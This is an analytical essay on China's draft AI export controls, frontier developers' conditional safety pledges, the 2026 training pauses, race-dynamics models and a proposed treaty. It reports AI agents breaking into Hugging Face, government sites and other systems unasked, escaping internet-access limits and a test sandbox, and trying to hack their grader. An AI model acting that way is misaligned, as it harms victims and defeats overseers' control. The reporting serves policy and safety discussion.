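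In Announcement 48, issued on 16 October, the two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue. Twenty-three concern AI, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts six of the AI technologies as prohibited and 17 as restricted. The public could comment until 15 November.

The additions were apparently still a draft in early December. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) described them as a proposal, and state media had reported only that the consultation had closed. The ministries' previous revision was open for comment in January 2025 and took effect under Announcement 28 of 2025 on 15 July, the day it was published. If this one takes as long, the licences would start around April 2027, possibly without a notice period.

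Another part of Announcement 48 took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any technology on the draft list, including exports already under way. The duty applies when a company sells the technology to a foreign buyer, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control. Jincheng Tongda & Neal gives licensing model weights as an example. Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. They must report the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected value, according to 經濟通's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026).

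Registration is not a licence and does not mean a technology is already in the catalogue. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision that came with an interim register, and thinks Beijing is collecting data on exports before it decides what to license.

### Three tests for a large model

The licence requirement would cover a large model's core technology, including its weights, important intermediate versions from training, source code, architecture, and methods for faster training or use. It would apply to a model that meets any one of three tests: at least 10^26 operations of training compute, at least two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten.

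| Test | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | Very probably below | Very probably below |
| Two trillion parameters | Above, with 2.8 trillion | Below |
| World top ten | Probably meets it | Depends on the ranking |

The compute test would currently cover no Chinese model, because the largest Chinese training runs used about a fifth of that amount. K3 is well above the parameter threshold. In October, ChinaTalk counted three other Chinese models above two trillion parameters: Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. DeepSeek had none, but ChinaTalk expects the next releases from DeepSeek, Z.ai and others to exceed two trillion. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

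The top-ten test is the hardest to apply. A model could qualify on overall performance, a specialised ability, safety, training efficiency or usage. The ministries did not name a ranking body, and leaderboards often disagree. K3 ranked first on a coding leaderboard, so it would probably qualify. V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American leaders in CAISI's tests and might miss the top ten for overall performance, but could still qualify on usage or efficiency.

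According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the rank that counts is the one the model holds at the time of export. This creates another difficulty, because a developer that publishes a new model often learns its rank only after outsiders have tried it, and by then the export has already happened.

Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal both read the draft as requiring a licence for a model with two trillion parameters, whatever data its developer used. They treat models trained on "important data", a Chinese legal category for data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety, as a separate item on the list. Some early reports described a narrower rule, including The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), which tied the tests to models trained on important data.

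### Why count parameters as well as operations?

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which much of the network consists of smaller networks called experts. A component called a router chooses a few experts for each token, so K3 uses about 3.7 percent of its parameters at a time. Because training compute depends on the active parameters, a developer can add many more experts without adding much compute.

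If Moonshot trained K3 on about 32 trillion tokens, its run matched the largest Chinese ones. Suppose it had instead used the same text to train a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token, with the same 2.8 trillion parameters:

6 × (2.8 × 10^12) × (3.2 × 10^13) ≈ 5.4 × 10^26 FLOP

The dense model would use more than five times the compute threshold, while the mixture-of-experts model would use a fifth of the threshold. Developers short of chips have a strong reason to choose the design that needs less compute, so ChinaTalk considers total parameters a much better proxy than operations for the leading Chinese models.

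Parameter counts can mislead too. A mixture-of-experts model is usually less capable than a dense model of the same total size, so its parameter count tends to overstate its capability. The test also misses smaller models trained with a lot of compute. Llama 3.1 405B has only a fifth of the parameters needed to reach the Chinese threshold, although Meta trained it with nearly twice as much compute as the largest Chinese runs used.

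A developer could also avoid needing a licence by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters and training the model on more text. Officials could at least check the parameter count, because anyone who has the weights can add it up, whereas estimating compute requires knowing how much text the developer used.

The top-ten test partly closes these gaps because it can cover an efficient model of any size. It also adjusts as the field advances, unlike the fixed American threshold. However, it creates uncertainty for developers, who can calculate a model's size in advance but can't know its leaderboard rank.

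### Different routes abroad

Under the draft, how a developer supplies a model matters as much as its size. The commerce ministry said in its published answers of 16 October that the central question is whether restricted technology leaves China. A foreign customer who sends questions to a model receives only its replies, so the ministry would not require a licence for this kind of access.

| What the developer of a restricted model does | Proposed treatment |
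|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use it through an app, a website or a programming interface | No licence |
| Supplies a lightweight version that runs on the user's device | No licence |
| Installs it on the developer's own cloud abroad | Licence, which may be automatic |
| Delivers the weights to a foreign customer | Licence |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | Automatic licence |
| Has already published the weights | Outside the controls |

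K3 and V4 Pro are already public, so the tests matter for their successors. The American AI Diffusion Rule also let foreigners use a model without possessing it, but it exempted open weights. China would bring new open releases into its licensing system and then readily allow them.

Under the table, a developer that wants to give its weights to one company in Germany may face an ordinary licence review, but it could get an automatic licence to publish them for everyone, including that company. A rule meant mainly to keep weights in China would restrict publication more tightly than a transfer to one company.

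Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns companies not to rely on these exceptions before the final rules appear. It also notes that the ministry has not defined "lightweight version" in detail, so calling a model on-device may not be enough to avoid the controls.

### What is unclear about posting weights

The ministry says that exports involving open-source AI would in effect be approved as soon as the developer files. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, asks whether this would just add paperwork or give Beijing a new way to control open-source developers. The answer depends on whether officials could delay or refuse a filing, and Akin notes the ministry has not released all the details.

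The exclusion for public technology covers weights that are already public, but a new model's weights become public only when the developer posts them, so the exclusion may not cover their first release. It is also unclear whether the registration duty applies to posting weights. Its list of exports mentions licensing technology for use abroad, but not uploading a file that anyone can download. However, the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing.

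On 22 October, an account run by China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. If so, both companies completed registration within six days of the announcement, which suggests that officials expect developers to register open releases and that developers can do so quickly. However, the broadcaster has an interest in showing that the system works, and registering is less demanding than getting a licence.

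Some foreign cloud companies partner with Chinese developers to offer their models. Z.ai, for example, offers its models through Amazon's cloud business. Colville told the *South China Morning Post* that the new requirements could delay or prevent such partnerships for the most capable open-weight models, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). A cloud company could still download the weights once the developer publishes them, but it could not prepare its service before the release.

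It is also unclear how the rule would treat a model that a Chinese company trained on rented chips in Indonesia or Europe. The finished weights might never have been in China, but the company would probably have sent its source code and model design abroad for training, and both are on the draft list. The ministry proposes automatic licences for joint research that uses foreign resources, but that category may or may not include ordinary chip rental.

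### What developers have done since October

Chinese developers have already become more cautious about some releases. Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg on 17 November that Alibaba had released the newest model in its flagship Qwen series without its weights. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

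The draft gives developers a reason to weaken a model's cyberattack abilities. Its prohibited technologies include AI that can generate and adapt malicious code well enough to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Colville's summary of that entry also includes escaping from a sandbox, an isolated test environment. Akin describes automatic licences only for restricted technologies, so developers might not be able to publish a model in a prohibited category at all. This could matter to Moonshot, because its K3 model broke out of a test environment belonging to Britain's AI Security Institute, although it did not try to enter other companies' websites. Nobody has said publicly whether K3 would meet the draft's technical thresholds for prohibition.

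Alibaba's decision is harder to attribute to the draft. An automatic licence for open release would give a company little reason to keep its weights private. Alibaba also sells cloud services and can earn more from a strong model if customers cannot run it elsewhere. It may have worried about the cyber prohibition or the uncertain licensing process, but it could have made the same decision for commercial reasons alone.

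Z.ai took precautions well before October. It carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. Tencent's release came only a few weeks after the draft, so the company may also have planned some of its changes before the draft appeared.

These dates do not rule out government influence. The commerce ministry says it consulted major companies before publishing the draft, and the reported talks about tiered controls took place in July or earlier. Developers may therefore have acted on the rules they expected.

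They also had their own reasons to worry about misuse. In October, the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become strong enough to do real harm. A company that took this seriously would have reduced its model's attack abilities even without an export rule.

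Removing attack material from the training data may protect open weights better than teaching a model to refuse. Users can easily undo refusals, but they have to train the model on suitable examples to restore a missing skill. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety company Fangcun AI, calls the method a good balance of cost and effectiveness but "not perfect". Ding and Anderson give no test scores, so it is unclear how much weaker the new models are.

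The draft may also have encouraged some developers to release large models early, since ChinaTalk points out that weights published before the final rules would be exempt. DeepSeek and MiniMax both released models in October, so at least some leading developers kept publishing.

### Why Beijing might want licences

Some Chinese commentators describe the draft as a way to protect intellectual property. Analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) say that China now exports technology as well as importing it and needs to prevent core technologies from leaving the country. The draft's coverage of source code and training methods fits this aim, since even open-weight developers usually keep these private.

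Concern for intellectual property also fits the case of Manus, a Chinese startup that had moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta. Chinese authorities reversed the deal after a security review. ChinaTalk reads the new rules on foreign control as a way to stop similar sales through export licensing, even if the company has left China. But this concern does not explain why the rules are so lenient about publishing weights, since publication reveals a model's design to every competitor.

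Other entries on the list plainly concern state security, and they would apply to some models far too small to meet the compute and parameter tests. They include models trained on the most sensitive Chinese data, AI agents for defence and government systems, and software that translates China's minority languages. A model trained on important data could be exempt from the training-data restriction if such data made up no more than 0.1 percent of its training data and the developer met several other conditions.

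*陸收緊AI大模型技術出口 反擊美國封鎖人工智慧晶片*, from Taiwan's 聯合新聞網, instead presents the draft as retaliation for American chip controls. China's commerce ministry denies that the draft is aimed at any country. Beijing has used the catalogue in a dispute with Washington before, adding recommendation algorithms in 2020 after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless it sold its American business. ChinaTalk also notes that in recent years the catalogue has mostly covered technologies, such as rare-earth processing, that give China leverage over other countries.

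Open-weight models would give Beijing less leverage than rare earths do. A factory needs new rare-earth magnets every month, but a company that has downloaded K3 can keep using it indefinitely. Beijing could withhold only future models, and threatening to do so would be less effective if an American or European developer published an equally good one.

The draft also overlaps with American rules, though this may not reflect agreement on safety. The ministry says it drew on international practice. Both countries use 10^26 operations as a threshold, and the draft's ban on tools for cyberattacks addresses a danger that worries officials in both. But the American state laws require large developers to assess catastrophic risks, while published descriptions of the Chinese draft include no such duty for large models. If approval really is automatic, a dangerous model could get a licence as quickly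 as a harmless one, unless it fell into a prohibited category.

Beijing seems to want foreigners to keep using Chinese models while it gains the power to stop a particular release. The best clue is the draft's lenient treatment of open releases. Publishing a model spreads its design and its dangers further than any private sale, so a government concerned mainly with protecting the design or limiting the dangers would have restricted publication most. Thorbecke reaches a similar view in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, arguing that Beijing is not cutting off access to models but is making clear that it can.

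Depending on how the final procedure works, officials might be able to use that power just by delaying a filing. If they did so for Kimi K4, open-weight models would fall further behind the best closed models until a developer elsewhere published a better open-weight model.

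## Developers' safety pledges and competitors who make none

If China's draft becomes law, officials there could hold back a model. In the United States, companies have mostly made that decision themselves. Since 2023, the leading developers have published policies describing the dangers that would lead them to delay a model or add safeguards. California has required the largest developers to publish such a policy since January 2026, but each company writes its own. A developer that waits can lose customers and staff, and the delay may achieve little if a less careful rival releases a similar model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have therefore all included provisions in their policies that address less careful rivals.

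### How the pledges provide for rivals

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, said the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, according to PC Gamer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) still promised "not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. But a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, since Anthropic would then add little to the risk. In that case, Anthropic would publicly admit the danger and press the American government to regulate.

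In February 2026, Anthropic made this reasoning, previously in a footnote, central to its policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The new policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

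An appendix describes when Anthropic would still delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

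Because of the word "all", Anthropic is released from its promise to match its rivals if even one outside developer reaches this level without convincing precautions. If that developer is close behind, Anthropic also no longer has the lead that would oblige it to wait. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still has an appendix on competitors.

OpenAI added its own clause in April 2025, when it updated its Preparedness Framework. It wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time.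 The more harm a rival's system can already do, the easier it is to argue that OpenAI's own system adds little, which weakens the condition on overall risk.

Google DeepMind took a similar position in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended its safeguards to the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

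| Policy | If rivals are careful | If a rival is not |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.1 | No training or deployment without the required safeguards | The same, but Anthropic might lower the requirements |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | Match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary | Delay only with a significant lead |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Keep its own requirements | May loosen them under four conditions |
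| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Apply the framework | May not apply all of it |

Researchers and commentators paid the most attention to Anthropic's change because the company had made the firmest promise. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe the old policy as a commitment to pause. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any developer's safety pledge worthless.

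If everyone expects a company to drop an absolute promise once it becomes expensive, a narrower promise may be more believable. But rivals can also take an unconditional pledge as assurance that the company won't overtake them if they slow down. Once every company's restraint depends on what the others do, each has to find out what the others are doing, and a company that wants to continue can usually cite a rival's actions as justification.

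### The incidents and pauses of summer 2026

The pledges concerned dangers that developers expected in the future. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. By late September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had also disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Most of these break-ins happened while the companies or their contractors were testing the models' hacking skills.

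In response, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release. It held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August. Anthropic reported at the end of August that it had stopped cyber evaluations by outside testers and had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

In September, OpenAI began a longer pause in training and evaluating its most capable models, after an agent in one of its training runs got around limits on its internet access and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI had also found that agents had gained unauthorised access to government websites. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* noted after OpenAI's statement of 30 November that it was still unclear whether this pause had ended. OpenAI also halted the release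 of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because its researchers were worried about the model's unauthorised behaviour.

None of these pauses depended on a promise from a competitor. OpenAI and Anthropic were also responding to failures in their own systems, which a company has reasons to fix whatever its rivals do.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that progress had sped up sharply since about the summer. The second was the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents had attacked targets without being asked to and had tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a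 similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei thought that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling advanced ones. Current models do show what can go wrong, so researchers could now use an extra year or two well. He proposed three steps:

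- Developers give outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether a company follows its own safety practices.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The second step is legally harder because competitors who agree to slow down together may violate antitrust law. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that Amodei wanted an American antitrust waiver for such talks. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei also wanted to keep chip controls on China and strengthen measures against distillation so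 that a slowdown would not let Chinese developers overtake American ones.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he accepted the shift towards safety would have a cost. Elon Musk endorsed the idea but doubted that research itself would slow. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he suggested companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

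Meta was less receptive. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, ETV Bharat reported on 15 September. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. His position is coherent, since a company can hold back a model it considers unsafe without agreeing to limit the pace of its research. But it gives competitors no assurance that Meta will wait if they do.

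Governments were also unwilling to take the role Amodei had given them. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI industry.

Some critics distrusted the proposal because of who made it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A general slowdown could protect the leader's position. Karpf's answer is to stop entrusting people like Amodei with so much power. A self-interested proposal can still be good, but his objection is a strong reason to let someone other than the leading companies set the pace.

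On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. It covers internal controls and outside auditors. Meta and xAI signed although they had resisted parts of the European Union's Code of Practice, which contains similar commitments. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes it as a commitment to self-police.

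### Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's reply

On 30 November Anthropic announced a larger sacrifice. It had delayed the start of pre-training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, again argued for slowing down without stopping. He said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety progress was unsatisfactory in January. Scripps News reports that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

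Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety work and was moving more than 100 others. The company was also building isolated computing clusters to protect its model weights from theft and had fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its systems. A thief could let other people copy a closed model, so this security work also protects against outsiders who make no pledge.

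How much a six-week pause matters depends on the size of Anthropic's lead. Amodei put the gap between leading American developers at a few months and the gap with China at 6 to 12 months. The British AI Security Institute measured a shorter lag of four to seven months for open-weight models in cyber tasks. Six weeks is about a fifth to a third of that lag. However, UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) points out that smaller research projects continue, so the pause probably sets Anthropic back by less than six weeks.

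Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Anthropic's own wait is about a sixth to a quarter as long. The difference may partly reflect a wish to test the idea first, but a company worried about being overtaken would also be likely to choose a shorter wait. Amodei thinks only legislation can secure general compliance.

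A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a reply. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show they have adequate safeguards at successive levels of capability. OpenAI argues that cautious companies need shared standards to keep working without falling behind in the market.

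OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a possible metric. Webtekno reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories would find it hard to compare their scores, and that the metric does not capture gains from letting a model reason before it answers. Altman and Brockman proposed no way to enforce the limits.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading on 19 November, rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement.

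### A race in which the leader cuts safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents one of the earliest models of when competition makes AI developers careless. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

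A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that the teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. The follower can let the leader win, which is worth (1 − *e*) × *s* to it. Or it can cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ and win, which is worth about *s* − Δ. Cutting safety pays if

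s − Δ > (1 − e) × s, which means s > Δ ÷ e

The follower will therefore undercut the leader if the leader's safety level exceeds Δ ÷ *e*. With a lead of 0.3 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the probability of disaster is 70 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the probability of disaster falls to 40 percent. A leader whose lead is at least as large as *e* can be completely safe.

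Additional teams make this worse by shrinking the lead. If the teams' capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two is 1 ÷ (*n* + 1) for *n* teams. With complete enmity, increasing the number of teams from two to five raises the average probability of disaster from 67 to 83 percent. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that teams can take greater risks when they know more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can calculate how much safety it must give up.

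Anthropic applies similar logic in its appendix, where it promises a delay for as long as it has a significant lead. But the model assumes a single race with one winner, in which safety always slows a company down. Several AI companies can make money at the same time, and a company whose agents break into other people's systems may lose more time than it saved by skipping safety work.

### When developers copy whoever is winning

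*To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts, 2020) uses evolutionary game theory, in which developers tend to copy strategies that have earned others more, instead of assuming that they calculate the best strategy. Each developer is either safe or unsafe. An unsafe developer works *v* times as fast as a safe one, but with probability *r* a disaster wipes out its gains.

When the final prize is close, it matters much more than profits along the way. Two safe developers have equal chances, so each can expect half the prize. A safe developer that meets an unsafe one gets nothing. If we adjust for the time saved, the four payoffs, as shares of the prize, are roughly these:

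| | Against a safe developer | Against an unsafe developer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Safe | 1/2 | 0 |
| Unsafe | v(1 − r) | v(1 − r) ÷ 2 |

Developers are better off all being safe than all being unsafe when 1/2 is more than *v*(1 − *r*) ÷ 2, that is, when *r* is above 1 − 1/*v*. But in a population split evenly between safe and unsafe developers, safe behaviour has the advantage only if *r* is above 1 − 1/(3*v*). If unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast as safe ones (*v* = 1.5), these two limits are about 33 and 78 percent.

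Between 33 and 78 percent, developers would all do better if everyone were safe, yet unsafe behaviour tends to spread. Above 78 percent, the danger to a developer's own gains is so large that safe behaviour spreads without any rule. Below 33 percent, developers gain more from speed than they lose to disasters, but this calculation leaves out harm to bystanders, so the public may not benefit.

Han and colleagues concluded that regulators should not apply the same rule to every race. They found that in a long race, where earnings along the way matter more, discouraging risk would reduce the total benefit under some conditions. To choose a rule, regulators would have to estimate the probability of disaster and the length of the race, and experts disagree widely about both.

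A later paper by Han, Lenaerts, Santos and Pereira, *Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development* (2022), models an arrangement closer to the pledges. Developers may agree to act safely or stay out of the agreement, and either their peers or a public authority punish those who agree and then break their word. Combining voluntary commitments with punishment produced good outcomes in all the short races the researchers considered. Those outcomes depend on the punishment, which the White House accord lacks. California's SB 53 comes closer because it requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, but it also lets them rewrite those frameworks.

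### An illustration with two rivals

The effect of a rival's behaviour depends on the kind of danger, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Two equal developers compete for a prize worth 100. If both comply with safety rules, each has a 50 percent chance of winning and can expect 50. If only one skips the rules, its chance rises to 70 percent, but its violation causes each developer an expected loss of 30. The violator can then expect 70 − 30 = 40, and the complier 30 − 30 = 0.

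If both developers skip the rules, their chances are equal again, and the result depends on whether the second violator adds to the harm. If the second violator adds another 30, each developer can expect 50 − 60 = −10. If one violator already causes all the harm, each can expect 50 − 30 = 20.

| A developer's choice | Rival complies | Rival skips safety |
|---|---:|---:|
| Comply | 50 | 0 |
| Skip safety, if the harms add up | 40 | −10 |
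| Skip safety, if one violator causes all the harm | 40 | 20 |

If each violation adds to the harm, a developer should comply whatever its rival does, because complying yields 50 rather than 40 when the rival complies and 0 rather than −10 when the rival violates. If a single violation causes all the harm, complying is still the best response to a rival that complies, but violating is better against one that violates, yielding 20 rather than 0. In that case, both developers may behave safely for years and stop as soon as each begins to suspect the other of violating.

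How much trust they need is easy to calculate. If a developer believes that its rival will comply with probability *q*, it can expect 50*q* from complying and 40*q* + 20(1 − *q*) from skipping safety. Complying is better when

50q > 20 + 20q, which means q > 2/3

The case for embedded evaluators is that they can make a developer more confident that its rival is keeping its safety pledge, even though they don't change any of the payoffs.

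Once one developer has broken the rules, the prospect of a worse disaster does not give a second developer a reason to comply. The second developer can expect 30 minus the loss from the disaster if it complies and 50 minus the same loss if it violates, so violating is better by 20 however large the loss is. Anthropic used much the same reasoning in its old footnote, which described the company's own addition to the risk as small.

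A penalty above 20 restores compliance, because skipping safety when the rival also skips it then brings less than 0. The penalty could be a fine, the threatened loss of chip supplies under the American rule of November 2026, or a sanction under a treaty. With these numbers, it is enough to penalise one developer. If an authority can impose a penalty of 25 on one developer but not on its foreign rival, the first developer complies whatever the rival does. A rival that knows this does best to comply as well, since 50 is better than 40. But if the rival bore less of the harm, so that its own carelessness reduced its payoff by only 10, it could expect 70 − 10 = 60 from skipping safety, and the authority would need a way to penalise it too.

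### How the developers' behaviour compares

Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026 is close to what the race models predict. Anthropic weakened its promise before any rival forced it to, because it expected that one eventually would. The pauses from August onwards are harder to explain with those models, because OpenAI and Anthropic gave up time while American and Chinese competitors continued.

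One explanation, based on the illustration, is that harm from break-ins largely adds up because each company's agents attack different victims. Each company also has to answer for its own agents' break-ins, so OpenAI had good reason to stop its agents even if Google's or Meta's were no safer. A published model with a dangerous capability is more like the case in which one violator causes all the harm, because once anyone can download it, another company achieves much less by withholding an equivalent. Developers should therefore find it easier to keep pledges about their own security than pledges to withhold capabilities that an open-weight model already has.

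The sacrifice may also have been smaller than the models assume. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which a company attracts staff and customers by being careful and competitors copy it to keep up. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and that those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. If being careful does attract staff and customers, a company gains less from skipping safety than the 20 percentage points in the illustration. The rise in Anthropic's shares fits this account but is weak evidence for it, because a newly listed company's shares can move for many reasons in a single morning.

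Altman's quick promise to admit evaluators is better evidence that one company's restraint can encourage another's. But he was promising to allow inspection, which is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying training. No other leading developer is known to have postponed a comparable training run in response to Anthropic's announcement, although only a few days had passed by early December.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also pulls its rivals into a race to build superintelligence, and that the "top" it is racing towards is still far from safe enough. Amodei partly agrees, writing that a leading company has more influence over others but that staying ahead also speeds up the field. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, that is a real drawback, because a strong additional team reduces everyone's lead. Whether better safety practices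 make up for this depends on how many competitors adopt them, and there is little evidence beyond Amodei's own account.

Developers that are behind have the least reason to join a safety pledge. A Chinese startup six months behind Anthropic gains from an American pause, and nobody in Washington can penalise it for ignoring the White House accord. Z.ai's security reviews and Tencent's removal of cyber functions show that Chinese developers take some precautions, but neither company has promised to pause. Anthropic's policy makes a significant lead a condition for delay, and Anthropic would be less able to claim one if the lag shrank.

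Anthropic will soon have to decide how far to act without its competitors. In its October roadmap, it promised a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). In the same month, it plans to either start training its next model or extend the delay.

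## A proposed treaty capping training, and those who would not join

A treaty could bind every developer in the countries that sign it, while safety pledges bind only the companies that make them. One of the strictest proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has long warned that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to ban large training runs everywhere, possibly for decades.

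Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that is substantially smarter than people at every mental task. Such a system's goals would come from training, which automatically adjusts billions of numbers, rather than from code that developers write. Nobody can interpret those numbers well enough to know how the system will act in unfamiliar situations. Scher and colleagues note that current models lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, although developers try to prevent it. They expect control to become harder as systems improve, and they consider even a 10 percent chance of human extinction unacceptable. The break-ins of summer 2026 support part of this argument, since OpenAI and Anthropic failed to control agents far short of superintelligence. The break-ins are much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction, on which expert estimates vary widely.

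The plan needs nearly every country to take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the closest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but let others continue, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

### What the draft would ban

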